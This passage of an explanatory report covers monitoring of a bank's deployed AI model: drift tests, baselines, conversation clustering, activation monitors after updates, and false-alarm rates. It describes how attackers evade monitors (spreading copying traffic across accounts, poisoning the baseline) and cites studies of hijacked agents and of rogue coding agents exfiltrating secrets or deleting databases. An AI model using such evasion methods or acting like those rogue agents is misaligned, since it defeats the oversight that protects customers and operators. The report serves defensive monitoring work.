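The operator can also choose which queries go into a window. Suppose a window of 1,500 queries from all customers contains 75 suspicious ones, all from newly opened accounts, which sent 300 queries in total. Restricting the window to new accounts raises the suspicious share from 5 to 25 per cent. An attacker can counter this by spreading the work over many kinds of account and adding ordinary queries. Anthropic reports that one reselling network controlled more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed copying traffic with unrelated customers' requests.

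Attackers can also pick queries that look more like normal ones, though such queries may be less useful to them. Liu and colleagues tried two ways of doing this against a service that classifies film reviews. Detection at the 5 per cent level fell from 84 per cent to 70 and 78 per cent, but the accuracy of the copied model also fell, from 76 to 67 per cent. They tested only one pair, and a more determined attacker might find a better compromise.

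A patient attacker might do more damage by getting attacks into the baseline. When Liu and colleagues replaced 5 per cent of the reference pool with attack queries, MMD detected 0.3 per cent of the windows that contained the same share of attacks, because those windows now matched the baseline. It also flagged 63 per cent of the harmless windows, because they no longer matched it.

### What the test can find at the bank

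If the bank takes one message from each conversation, a window of 1,500 messages fills in about 11 minutes, which gives about 133 windows a day. The hardest attack in the trial made up 5 per cent of a window, or 75 messages. The bank's serious failures occur in 1 conversation in 10,000, an average of 0.15 per window, so about 86 per cent of windows contain none.

This test cannot find the bank's failures. Their share of 1 in 10,000 is 500 times smaller than 5 per cent, so the signal is 250,000 times weaker. To compensate with a larger window, the bank would need about 375 million messages, which would take more than five years to collect. Liu and colleagues also examined only what users sent, while the failures are in the assistant's replies. The bank could run the same test on replies, but the failures would be just as diluted.

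The rise in account closures is a much better target. It adds about 120 messages to each window, more than the 75 attack queries that MMD detected 59 per cent of the time. Each message will probably give a weaker signal than in most of the trial, because a question about closing an account resembles other banking questions more than an encyclopedia resembles a film review. But the rise lasts for weeks, so the bank can test for it thousands of times, although repeated testing also produces more false alarms.

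### Finding out what has changed

An MMD alarm is a single number for 1,500 messages. To get a first clue to what changed, the bank can use the same calculation to find each message's average similarity to the rest of the window and subtract its average similarity to the baseline. The messages with the largest differences belong to the groups that have grown most. Somebody still has to read them, and several hundred messages are hard to summarise by eye.

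Anthropic built a tool for reading traffic at this scale. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works.

1. A language model notes several attributes of each conversation, such as the language and the task the user wants done.
2. An embedding model converts one attribute, for example the task, into numbers. A method called k-means then sorts the conversations into k groups, by assigning each to the nearest of k centres, moving every centre to the average of its group, and repeating.
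3. A language model reads samples from each group and writes a title and a summary.
4. A language model helps to arrange the groups into a hierarchy, from broad subjects such as writing down to narrow ones.
5. Staff explore the result on a map, which they can colour by a group's size or how fast it is growing.

In a test on 19,476 artificial chats, Clio placed 94 per cent in the right broad category, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. Artificial chats are probably tidier than real ones. A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, so the bank could process a full day's conversations for about $98.

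Groups of conversations can reveal coordination that no single conversation does. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) describes a network of automated accounts, found by the company in September 2024, that used similar prompts to produce spam for search engines. None of the conversations broke the rules individually. Tamkin and colleagues point out that some of the accounts they caught with Clio wrote in formats that a search for matching text would have missed.

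Grouping can also show where other monitors fail. The researchers had a language model rate how concerning each conversation was, then compared each group's average rating with how often Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged conversations in that group. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs and discussions of monsters' strength in Dungeons & Dragons. At the bank, a similar comparison might show that the monitor keeps flagging questions about inheritance. The researchers treated the model's ratings as correct, but the model can make mistakes too.

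To explain a shift, the bank has to sort both periods into the same groups. If it reruns k-means every week, the groups change, and a topic may seem to grow because its group has absorbed a neighbouring one. *LLM-Guided Lifecycle-Aware Clustering of Multi-Turn Customer Support Conversations* (2026) deals with this by keeping an initial set of groups and having a language model assign new complaints to them. It uses other prompts to split or merge groups when necessary and to describe how the traffic has drifted.

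Google researchers have since removed embeddings from the process. *Calliope* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026) argues that it makes little sense to have a language model write a rich summary, reduce it to numbers for grouping, and then have a model work out what the group has in common. Calliope instead has a model write a short summary and a few keywords for each conversation. It counts the keywords, has a model propose topics from the most common ones, and has a model assign each summary to a topic. It then repeats these steps within each topic. If the bank wants to know about complaints rather than products, it can say so in the prompt.

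The researchers mainly compared Calliope with Urania, an earlier method that uses embeddings and, like Calliope, can add random noise to protect users' privacy. Calliope matched human-supplied labels better and described its topics more accurately. The two methods performed about equally when the researchers judged only how well each had grouped the conversations. This suggests that Calliope's advantage lies mostly in naming topics, which still helps a manager who has to act on them.

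None of these tools is likely to find the bank's 20 daily failures. Tamkin and colleagues state that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse, and cannot prove that a behaviour is absent. Clio also normally discards small groups to protect privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of whether Clio's summaries leak private information, gives a group of fewer than 50 chats as an example of what Clio would remove, so all 20 failures could be discarded even if they fell into one group. Anthropic turns this limit off for safety investigations, but failures as different as a leaked address and an invented refund would probably be placed in separate groups, each among ordinary conversations on the same subject. Calliope has a similar problem because it relies on the most common keywords.

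### From a shift to its cause

Even a clear description of a shift does not identify its cause. Suppose MMD raises alarms all Monday and the grouping shows that questions about savings rates have tripled. The bank may have launched a new account, a newspaper may have printed a table of the best rates, or a competitor may be collecting the assistant's answers. The questions could be worded much the same in all three cases.

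Running the test separately on prompts and replies helps narrow down the cause of a shift. If only the replies have shifted, the most likely cause is a change in the assistant, which the bank can check for with its fixed probes. If both have shifted, customers are probably asking about different things, although the assistant may have changed as well.

The bank also needs evidence from outside the messages. Anthropic noticed the unusual volume and structure of the copying prompts, but it identified the companies responsible from IP addresses, request metadata, traces of the infrastructure behind the requests and, in some cases, reports from industry partners. In its search-engine case, it investigated accounts before removing them and did not automatically punish users for belonging to a suspicious group. This caution matters more at a bank, where a group called "closing an account and moving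 the balance" could contain both customers who have found a better rate and customers whom a fraudster is coaching over the phone. The bank can tell them apart by checking where the money is going or by calling them.

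## Setting a baseline and telling drift from noise

The bank needs a baseline of normal traffic before it can identify unusual messages or windows. Nearest-neighbour distance, the z-score and MMD all depend on that baseline, so a poor one makes all three unreliable. If the bank collects its baseline in a quiet week in March, normal payday traffic will trigger alarms every payday.

Practitioners find this step hard. At the NIST workshops, Rao and colleagues heard participants ask what assumptions monitoring should start from and whether anyone had established a baseline. Participants also wanted "deviation thresholds", which would define how far a system could depart from the baseline before triggering a review or repair. The survey lists baselines and thresholds as a gap and offers no method for setting either. In the review by Naveed and colleagues, 15 of the 94 sources report trouble with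 thresholds and the quality of alerts, and 9 report trouble telling drift from seasonal variation and noise. Eighteen offer some way of measuring drift, but mostly for structured data such as tables of transactions. The review lists drift in LLM outputs as an open problem.

### Choosing the sample

The baseline period should cover every regular cycle in the traffic. One week at the bank includes nights and weekends, a month adds payday, and only a full year includes the January rush for tax statements.

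A long baseline averages over these cycles, so normal traffic can look abnormal. Suppose lost cards account for 4 per cent of all conversations but 20 per cent of those between 2 and 3 a.m. Traffic in that hour will then look abnormal every night. The bank can instead compare each window with past messages from the same hour of the same weekday. A week has 168 such hours, and four weeks of traffic would supply an average of about 33,000 conversations for each. Yearly events are harder to handle this way, since last January's traffic may have gone to a different model or to no model. The bank needs a calendar of these events for reviewers to check before they investigate an alarm.

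A larger baseline sample gives the bank better control over false alerts. Suppose the bank sets a threshold that 1 per cent of baseline messages exceed. In a baseline of 1,000 messages, only ten do, so the threshold's position depends heavily on chance. If the messages are independent, the true false-positive rate could easily be from 0.5 to 1.7 per cent, or about 1,000 to 3,400 false alerts a day. With 100,000 messages, the range narrows to between 0.94 and 1.06 per cent. The extra messages help much less if they all come from a single unusual afternoon.

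The bank must also decide which customers share a baseline. Suppose 1,000 conversations a day, or 0.5 per cent of the total, are in Welsh. If the embedding model places Welsh far from English, these conversations could account for up to half of the 2,000 daily false alerts. With their own baseline, they would produce about ten. A separate baseline also makes faults in a small group easier to find. A fault in one in five Welsh conversations would affect one or two messages in an ordinary window of 1,500, but 300 in a window of the same size containing only Welsh messages.

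That window takes a day and a half to fill, though, compared with 11 minutes for all traffic. The bank could also separate business customers from personal ones, and card questions from mortgage questions, but each split shrinks the samples and adds tests that can raise false alarms. Naveed and colleagues found that subgroup checks receive less attention than most other techniques, so the bank will have little published experience to guide it.

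### Starting with no traffic

On launch day the bank has no traffic to build a baseline from. Old transcripts from human advisers cover the right subjects, but people write differently to a person than to an AI assistant. Employees who try the assistant know the products too well, and the risk team's test conversations contain far too many attacks.

Naveed and colleagues propose that software could suggest initial thresholds from a description of the system, its purpose and the consequences of failure. Historical data would inform the thresholds only after someone had checked that the data suited the current model, operating conditions and season. The bank would then test the thresholds on a later period, and system owners would approve them. This is a recommendation for future research, and nobody in the review has tried it.

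The bank could follow the same logic by opening the assistant to 5 per cent of customers for four weeks, which would yield about 280,000 conversations. It could set its thresholds on the first fortnight and check them on the second. If a threshold meant to flag 1 per cent of messages flags 4 per cent in the second fortnight, the traffic is still changing and the baseline isn't ready. Such a change is quite likely, because people like to test a new chatbot with off-topic requests. Staff should read a sample of these conversations and remove any attacks or failures they find before using the rest as the baseline.

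During the pilot, the bank can use methods that need no sample of past traffic. An LLM judge can start on the first day, and the risk team can record reference answers to fixed probes before the first customer uses the system.

### Fixed and moving baselines

Traffic changes for good reasons as well as bad ones, so a baseline eventually goes out of date. If the bank never updates it, legitimate growth will keep raising alarms, but automatic updates can make a harmful change part of the baseline before anyone notices.

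Suppose the bank launches a savings account in week 3, and questions about savings jump from 2 to 6 per cent of conversations and stay there. From week 1, scammers also coach victims to ask how to raise their transfer limits. These questions start at 1 per cent of conversations and rise by a quarter of a percentage point every week. The bank raises an alarm when a topic's share exceeds its baseline by more than 1 percentage point. The fixed baseline keeps the original shares, and the moving baseline is the average of the previous four weeks.

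| Week | Savings: share | Above fixed baseline | Above moving baseline | Transfer limits: share | Above fixed baseline | Above moving baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6% | 4 | 4 | 1.75% | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 6% | 4 | 3 | 2% | 1 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 6% | 4 | 2 | 2.25% | 1.25 | 0.63 |
| 6 | 6% | 4 | 1 | 2.5% | 1.5 | 0.63 |
| 7 | 6% | 4 | 0 | 2.75% | 1.75 | 0.63 |
| 52 | 6% | 4 | 0 | 14% | 13 | 0.63 |

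The fixed baseline detects the scam in week 5 but also triggers an alarm about the savings account every week for the rest of the year. The moving baseline triggers no alarms about savings after week 5. However, it never triggers one about transfer limits, even when they reach 14 per cent of all conversations, because the baseline rises as fast as the scam traffic.

The full contamination tests by Liu and colleagues show how the damage varies with the attack's share of the baseline. The table gives the percentage of windows that MMD flagged in one run.

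| Attack's share of the baseline | Windows with no attack | Windows with 5% attack | Windows with 10% attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1 | 59.7 | 90.0 |
| 1% | 1.1 | 31.0 | 88.6 |
| 5% | 62.7 | 0.3 | 57.4 |
| 10% | 93.9 | 62.6 | 0.0 |

The results depend almost entirely on the difference between the two shares. When they differed by 5 points in either direction, MMD flagged 57 to 63 per cent of windows. A bank whose baseline had absorbed an attack might therefore get its first alarm on the day the attacker stopped. Contamination of 1 per cent may be worse in practice, because it halved detection of the most diluted attacks without increasing false alarms, so nothing would alert the bank to the problem.

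Liu and colleagues suggest several precautions, including a trusted initial sample, controlled updates and regular recalibration, but did not test them. The next table applies some possible remedies to the bank's two changes.

| Remedy | Savings account | Transfer limits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving baseline that ends eight weeks before the current week begins | Alarms in weeks 3 to 13 | Alarms from week 5 | Misses rises slower than about 0.1 points a week |
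| Fixed baseline beside a moving one | Both raise alarms in weeks 3 to 5, then only the fixed one | Only the fixed one, from week 5 | Legitimate changes keep raising alarms |
| Fixed baseline that staff update after review | Alarms until staff accept the change | Alarms from week 5 | Staff must read samples and may misjudge them |

The last two remedies work well together. When both baselines raise an alarm, something has probably changed quickly, and a reviewer can look for a launch or a software release. When only the fixed baseline raises one, the cause is either a slow change or an earlier sudden change that should already be in the alarm log. Staff then read a sample of the new messages and add them to the fixed baseline only if they are harmless. The bank should also keep earlier versions of that baseline, in case a reviewer mistakes the scam victims for ordinary customers who want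 higher limits.

The bank's own interventions also change the traffic. If it adds a scam warning to the transfer page, the number of questions about limits may fall for that reason alone. A participant at the NIST workshops asked how such interventions affect drift monitoring, and Rao and colleagues record no answer. By logging its interventions, the bank could at least identify which alarms might come from its own actions.

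### Three kinds of drift

The examples so far have concerned what customers send, which is only one of three things that determine how often the assistant fails:

failure rate = Σₓ Σᵧ P(x) M(y | x) h(x, y).

P(x) is the share of traffic made up of prompt x, M(y | x) is the probability that the assistant answers it with response y, and h(x, y) is 1 if that response is a failure and 0 otherwise. Input drift is a change in P, and model drift is a change in M. h can also change, when a correct response becomes wrong or the reverse.

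The older machine learning literature uses other names. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) call a change in the inputs "data drift" and a change in the relationship between inputs and predictions "concept drift". They explain that operators often watch for shifts in inputs and predictions because they do not have the correct answers. The 2026 review found that only two of its sources monitor concept drift, which it defines as a change in the relationship between inputs and the outcomes a model should predict. A change in h is the nearest equivalent for an LLM.

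| Change at the bank | Prompts | Replies | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers ask about a new savings account, which the assistant explains well | Shift | Shift | Unchanged |
| An update makes the assistant drop warnings about fees | No shift | Shift | Rises |
| The overdraft fee goes up, but the assistant still quotes the old price list | No shift | No shift | Rises |

In the first case, the monitor raises an alarm about a success. In the last case, customers ask the same questions and get the same answers as before, so no comparison with past traffic can reveal the fault. If 3 per cent of conversations concern the overdraft fee, the assistant misinforms 6,000 customers a day.

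The bank therefore still needs a labelled sample, which staff create by choosing conversations at random and grading them against current facts, including the new price list. If they grade 200 conversations a day, the chance that a day's sample contains no overdraft questions is about 0.2 per cent. The sample is nearly useless for detecting the serious failures that occur in 1 conversation in 10,000, because it would include one only about every 50 days.

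Labels are also slow and expensive to obtain, and acting on an alert can make them impossible to obtain. If the bank blocks a suspicious reply, it never learns whether that reply would have harmed the customer.

Combining human grades with a model's reduces the number of human labels needed. A judge model grades a large sample, staff grade a small part of it, and the difference between their grades on that part corrects the judge's overall failure rate. Suppose the judge flags failures in 2 per cent of 20,000 conversations. Staff grade 500 of the 20,000 and find 13 failures, where the judge had flagged 8. The judge's rate was 1 percentage point too low on these, so the corrected estimate is 3 per cent.

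*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines human and model labels in a similar way to monitor an LLM that answers questions. The method shortened the average time to an alarm, and more accurate labelling models gave tighter estimates. The questions came from benchmarks with known answers, such as tests of medical knowledge and common sense, which are easier to grade than a conversation about a disputed payment. The correction stops working when failures are very rare, because the small human-labelled sample will usually contain none.

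### One hundred and thirty-three tests a day

Even with a perfect baseline and no drift, chance produces some alarms. The bank fills about 133 windows a day, so a test with a 5 per cent false-positive rate gives about 7 false alarms daily. At the 0.3 per cent that MMD achieved, the bank would get one every two and a half days. In practice, false alarms will also cluster, since a harmless event such as payday can affect dozens of windows in a row.

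The bank could use a stricter threshold, but to get one false alarm a year, it would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 48,500, or 0.002 per cent. It could not find that threshold from 1,000 calibration scores, the number Liu and colleagues used. A threshold that strict would also miss small changes, however long they lasted, because the test does not combine scores across windows.

### Adding up small changes

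The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is a method from the 1950s that carries evidence forward from one window to the next. The bank first converts each window's score into z, the number of standard deviations above its normal average. It then updates a running total:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k).

The bank subtracts the allowance k, often 0.5, from each score, so ordinary variation tends to pull the total back towards zero. The total cannot fall below zero, so a long quiet period cannot offset a later change. With k = 0.5 and a starting total of zero, scores of 1.2, 0.9, −0.1 and 1.6 give totals of 0.7, 1.1, 0.5 and 1.6. The bank raises an alarm when the total, S, exceeds a limit h.

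If the scores are independent and normally distributed, CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 gives a false alarm about every 940 windows, or about once a week. When the average score rises by one standard deviation, it takes about 10 windows to raise an alarm, which is just under two hours. Testing each window separately, with the same false alarm rate, would take about 52 windows, or more than nine hours.

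These figures depend on knowing how normal scores behave. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) points out that classic methods assume normal data follow a known or simple distribution, which is impractical for text entering and leaving generative AI. Each item in such a stream may also depend on the ones before it, as *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes. At the bank, for example, a customer who gets a useless reply will probably ask again.

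Settings that work for one model may also fail for another. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) developed detection rules on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B, in long dialogues that either drifted on a schedule or stayed stable. CUSUM detected 6 of 18 drifting dialogues with Llama and 1 of 18 with Gemma. A simple threshold on a different score detected 11 and 16, but it also raised false alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 stable dialogues. The samples are small, but the results are a good reason to set alarm limits using the bank's own traffic. Chauvin and colleagues similarly required a change to stand out from each endpoint's own past variation.

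### Betting against "no change"

A test martingale controls false alarms without assuming a bell curve. It works like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The bank starts with imaginary wealth of 1. After each window it multiplies its wealth by a factor E, which may be large or small but must average no more than 1 if the claim is true:

Wₜ = E₁ × E₂ × … × Eₜ.

One way to get E is from a p-value, the probability of a score at least this extreme when nothing has changed. Setting E = 1/(2√p) works because it averages exactly 1 when p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the wealth by 5, 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and 1 halves it. If the wealth starts at 1 and five windows have p-values of 0.04, 0.25, 0.01, 0.04 and 0.01, the wealth after each window is 2.5, 2.5, 12.5, about 31 and about 156.

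The bank raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 1/α. If nothing has changed, the probability that this ever happens is at most α:

P(W ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

This is Ville's inequality. To see why it holds, suppose the bank stops betting as soon as its wealth reaches 1/α. In a fair or losing game, its average wealth when it stops cannot exceed the 1 it started with. But that average is at least 1/α times the probability of reaching 1/α, so the probability cannot exceed α. With a limit of 100, the chance of any false alarm over the life of the assistant is at most 1 per cent. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026), which uses the same bound to decide when a model can stop reasoning, notes that the bound holds however often anyone checks the wealth.

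The weakness is that wealth shrinks while traffic is normal. With the factor above, a typical day of normal traffic would reduce it from 1 to less than a hundred-billionth. If the assistant then broke and wealth doubled in each window, it would take about 37 windows, or nearly seven hours, for wealth to return to 1.

E-detectors solve this by restarting, much as CUSUM does when its total returns to zero. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) notes that any test martingale can be turned into an e-detector with almost no extra work. In the simplest version, the bank resets its wealth to 1 whenever it falls below 1. The average time to a false alarm is then guaranteed to be at least as many windows as the limit, so a limit of 48,500 gives an average of at least a year. If a real change doubled the wealth in each window, it would raise an alarm in 16 windows, or about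 three hours.

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to deployed models. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) monitored the scores of four classifiers, using 500 harmless scores as the reference. One shared setting kept the false-alarm rate at or below 1 per cent for all four. The formal guarantee holds only if the new traffic resembles the reference in everything but order, and harmless drift breaks this condition, as the paper notes. Ville's inequality limits false alarms caused by chance, so it would not prevent one caused by a harmless change in traffic on payday.

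Test martingales can also use a fixed or a moving baseline. Many compute their p-values by ranking each new score among all earlier ones. After a change, the new scores join the ranking and start to look ordinary, which *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) calls test-time contamination. It describes a remedy that ranks every score against a fixed reference sample and reduces the winnings to allow for errors in that sample.

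*WATCH* (2025) tries to raise alarms only for changes that matter. It adjusts to harmless shifts in the inputs and runs a second martingale on the inputs alone. If only the second martingale grows, the inputs have changed harmlessly, but if only the first grows, the relationship between inputs and correct outputs has probably changed.

*Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) monitors models that predict which borrowers will default. It takes the number of defaults each month as given and tests whether the model still ranks the right loans as risky, so a recession that doubled defaults would not by itself cause an alarm. Both methods need to know the correct outputs. A bank learns about defaults automatically, but it learns whether the assistant misquoted a fee only if somebody checks.

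### When an update makes the monitor stale

A model update can also ruin the monitor even if the traffic stays the same. The risk is greatest for activation monitors, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. A developer trains such a monitor on one version of the model and often leaves it unchanged when the model changes.

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested this with two open-weight models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. Duan trained four monitors. Three detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, and personal information, and the fourth distinguishes unsafe requests from safe ones that look unsafe. Duan then applied twelve kinds of update to the models and measured how well the unchanged monitors worked afterwards. The tests covered 2,520 cases, with readings from six depths in each model and five training samples.

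Five of the updates used quantization, which compresses the model. The others used LoRA, which takes little compute and trains a model further by adding a small set of new weights. Duan tested LoRA with the new weights kept separate, with the weights merged into the model, and on a compressed model (QLoRA).

| Update | Cases where AUC fell by at least 0.05 | Cases where AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
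| Quantization | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, separate | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Further training often harmed the monitors, while compression mostly did not. The monitor for personal information was the most fragile, with a large drop in 57 per cent of cases, compared with 8 per cent for the monitor of unsafe and merely unsafe-looking requests. This is a problem for a bank worried about leaked account details. However, two of the seven training updates dealt specifically with personal information, which may partly explain the result.

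A small fall in AUC can also mask a large rise in missed cases. For the high-stakes monitor, AUC typically fell by only 0.014, but the detection rate at a 1 per cent false-positive rate typically fell by 12 percentage points. Neither measure is based on the old alarm threshold, so a bank that kept that threshold could see even worse performance.

The 2,520 cases are far from independent, since they come from two fairly small models and only seven training updates, three of which are merged copies of three others. The difference between compression and training is large enough to hold despite this, but the exact percentages may not apply to other models.

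Most of the damage was easy to repair. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new versions of a model and calculated a transformation from the new internal activity back to the old. He then applied the unchanged monitor to the transformed activity. In a separate set of 216 cases, 105 needed no repair and this method repaired the other 111, so he never had to fall back on adjusting the scores or retraining with labels. His definition of a repair was lenient, since the monitor only had to regain half of its lost AUC or exceed 0.70. But the monitor for personal information recovered fully, to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates.

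The repair requires access to the internal activity of both versions, so the provider has to do it rather than a bank that rents the model. After an unannounced update, the bank may no longer have access to the old version.

Monitors that read only text are easier to reuse with a new model, but parts of them also become outdated. A new model may write longer or friendlier replies, which could all look unusual compared with the old ones. If the bank changes its embedding model, it must recalculate the entire baseline, because embeddings from different models are not comparable. When the bank itself plans to change the LLM, it can replay a recent day's prompts through the new one before the switch. Staff can check a sample of these replies and use the rest as the first baseline for the new version.

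## False alarms and alert fatigue

Suppose the bank's monitor flags 90 per cent of serious failures and 1 per cent of harmless conversations. On an ordinary day it flags 18 of the 20 failures. It also flags about 2,000 of the 199,980 harmless conversations, so only 18 of its roughly 2,018 alerts, or 0.9 per cent, are real. If each alert takes five minutes to review, reviewing them all takes about 168 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than 20 people.

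### Why most alerts are false

Let π be the prevalence, TPR the true-positive rate and FPR the false-positive rate. Real problems that the monitor flags make up a share π × TPR of all traffic, and harmless items that it flags make up a share (1 − π) × FPR. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

precision = π × TPR / [π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR].

For the bank this is 0.00009 / (0.00009 + 0.009999), or about 0.009. Written as odds, the formula is simpler:

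odds that an alert is real = [π / (1 − π)] × [TPR / FPR].

The second factor is 90, so an alert multiplies the odds of a failure by 90. That is strong evidence, but the odds were 1 to 9,999 before the alert, so they rise to only about 1 to 111.

| True-positive rate | False-positive rate | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Precision | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 18 | 2,000 | 0.9% | 168 |
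| 100% | 1% | 20 | 2,000 | 1.0% | 168 |
| 90% | 0.1% | 18 | 200 | 8% | 18 |
| 90% | 0.01% | 18 | 20 | 47% | 3 |

Catching every failure would hardly improve precision, but cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth would raise it about ninefold. A bank choosing between two products should therefore compare their false-positive rates first.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies the same argument to programs that search computer logs for break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is judging a test result by the test's accuracy while ignoring how rare the condition is. The paper's first example is a 99 per cent accurate test for a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000, the same rate as the bank's failures. A patient who tests positive has about a 1 per cent chance of being ill.

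Axelsson imagined a small network that logs a million records a day, including ten from each of two break-ins. Even a detector that flagged all 20 of those records could flag only about 1 in 100,000 harmless records if two-thirds of its alarms were to be real. He concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for such systems.

### Test sets with too many attacks

Published tests often conceal the problem of false alarms because attacks are common in them. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of detectors for hijacked agents. An attacker hijacks an agent by planting instructions in something it reads, such as an email, and the detectors look for signs of this in the record of the agent's tool calls. Attacks or anomalies made up 16 to 86 per cent of the test samples, and no evaluation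 varied that share. The researchers found these evaluations through targeted searches and may have missed others.

They also ran their own tests, mostly on AgentDrift, a public collection of 12,536 synthetic agent sessions in areas such as email, banking and coding. One detector applied logistic regression to the tools an agent had called and to features of its behaviour, such as the number of calls. Its AUC was 0.879. AUC measures how well a detector ranks attacked sessions above harmless ones, so it is the same whether attacks make up half the traffic or a millionth.

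The researchers set the alert threshold to catch 80 per cent of the attacks in the training data. On new sessions, the detector caught 77.1 per cent of attacks and flagged 19.2 per cent of harmless sessions. If 2 per cent of sessions were attacks, its precision would be 7.6 per cent, or about 12 false alerts for every true one. If 0.1 per cent were attacks, precision would fall to 0.4 per cent. At the bank's attack prevalence and traffic volume, the detector would raise more than 38,000 false alerts a day.

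A small neural network that read the tool calls in order had an only slightly higher AUROC, 0.936. Its precision at 2 per cent prevalence was about three times as high, at 23.8 per cent, because it flagged only 4.5 per cent of harmless sessions. However, it caught fewer attacks, 68.2 per cent. A buyer could not tell from the two AUROCs alone how different the review queues would be.

Precision also depends on how many of the harmless sessions in the test are easy to mistake for attacks. The logistic regression flagged 38.7 per cent of these "hard negatives" in AgentDrift, but only 11.8 per cent of ordinary harmless sessions. At 2 per cent prevalence, its precision would be 11.7 per cent if none of the harmless sessions were hard negatives and 3.9 per cent if all were. The main figure of 7.6 per cent comes from a mixture in which 27 per cent of the harmless sessions were hard negatives.

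At the bank, a hard negative might be a message from a daughter asking for access to her late father's account, or from a customer who pastes in a scam message to ask whether it is genuine. A television report about fraud could bring in thousands of questions about scams. Precision would then fall even though the assistant, the monitor and the number of real failures had not changed.

### Unfamiliar tools and unfamiliar data

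Abbasi and colleagues tested what happens when an agent gets new tools by hiding the names of tools that the detectors had learned in training. The table compares the results when all the tools were familiar and when none were.

| Detector | AUROC, all familiar | AUROC, none familiar | False-positive rate, all familiar | False-positive rate, none familiar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on behaviour only | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28% | 28% |
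| Logistic regression on behaviour and tools | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19% | 66% |
| Neural network on the sequence of tools | 0.936 | 0.674 | 5% | 74% |

The ranking of the detectors reversed completely. The crossover came when roughly half the tool calls involved a familiar tool. The neural network had an input for "unknown tool", but no training session had used it, so its effect on the score was arbitrary. Hiding some tool names at random during training largely fixed this. The network's false-positive rate then stayed between 5 and 7 per cent, and its AUROC with no familiar tools was 0.794. A bank that gives its assistant a new tool for disputing payments should check the false-alarm rate before it releases the tool to everyone.

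The detectors did even worse on a different collection of sessions. The researchers trained them on AgentDrift and tested them on AgentDojo, which contains recorded runs of several commercial models. All had AUROCs between 0.473 and 0.520, no better than guessing. A detector based on word frequencies scored 0.999 when trained and tested on AgentDrift and 0.996 when trained and tested on AgentDojo, but only 0.520 when trained on AgentDrift and tested on AgentDojo.

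It had learned quirks of how each dataset was built. In AgentDrift's training data, the token "2026" appeared in 74 per cent of harmless sessions and 5 per cent of attacked ones. In AgentDojo, five fixed attack phrases appeared in 99.6 per cent of hijacked sessions and in no harmless ones. The safe-text detector T3 may also have learned such quirks.

One monitor, Meta's AlignmentCheck, did transfer. It uses an LLM to judge whether each of an agent's actions serves the user's request. It needed no training on either collection, and its AUROC on AgentDojo was 0.930 with Llama 3.3 as the judge and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. At 2 per cent prevalence, however, Llama's verdicts would have a precision of only 9.6 per cent on AgentDojo. Claude's would have a precision of 32 per cent on AgentDojo but only 5.4 per cent on AgentDrift. The 32 per cent figure is uncertain (range 20 to 59 per cent)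 because AgentDojo supplied only 392 harmless sessions.

### LLM judges at lower prevalence

*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results from testing monitors on artificial sessions in which a coding agent either did its task faithfully or went rogue, for example by sending out secrets or deleting a database. An LLM judge using GPT-4.1-mini flagged 95.4 per cent of the rogue sessions and 5.6 per cent of the clean ones. By the paper's calculation, 60 per cent of the judge's alerts would be real if 8.1 per cent of sessions were rogue.

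They chose 8.1 per cent as a realistic and even cautious figure, but for many services it would be alarmingly high. If only 0.1 per cent of sessions were rogue, the same judge's precision would be

0.001 × 0.954 / (0.001 × 0.954 + 0.999 × 0.056) ≈ 0.017,

or 1.7 per cent. At the bank's prevalence it would be 0.17 per cent, with about 11,200 false alerts a day. The false-positive rate is itself uncertain, because 5.6 per cent of 108 clean sessions is just six false alarms. The true rate could easily be anywhere from 2.6 to 11.6 per cent, which would put precision at 0.1 per cent prevalence between 3.6 and 0.8 per cent.

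Some true alerts may also look false to the person who opens them. Felicia and colleagues tested a monitor that searched for 847 suspicious text patterns. It flagged 86.1 per cent of rogue sessions, but over three-quarters of those alerts came before the agent had done anything wrong. These early alerts count towards recall, but a reviewer who opened one immediately would find ordinary code and close it. The monitor also flagged 77.8 per cent of clean sessions, so at 8.1 per cent prevalence its precision was 8.9 per cent, barely better than picking sessions at random.

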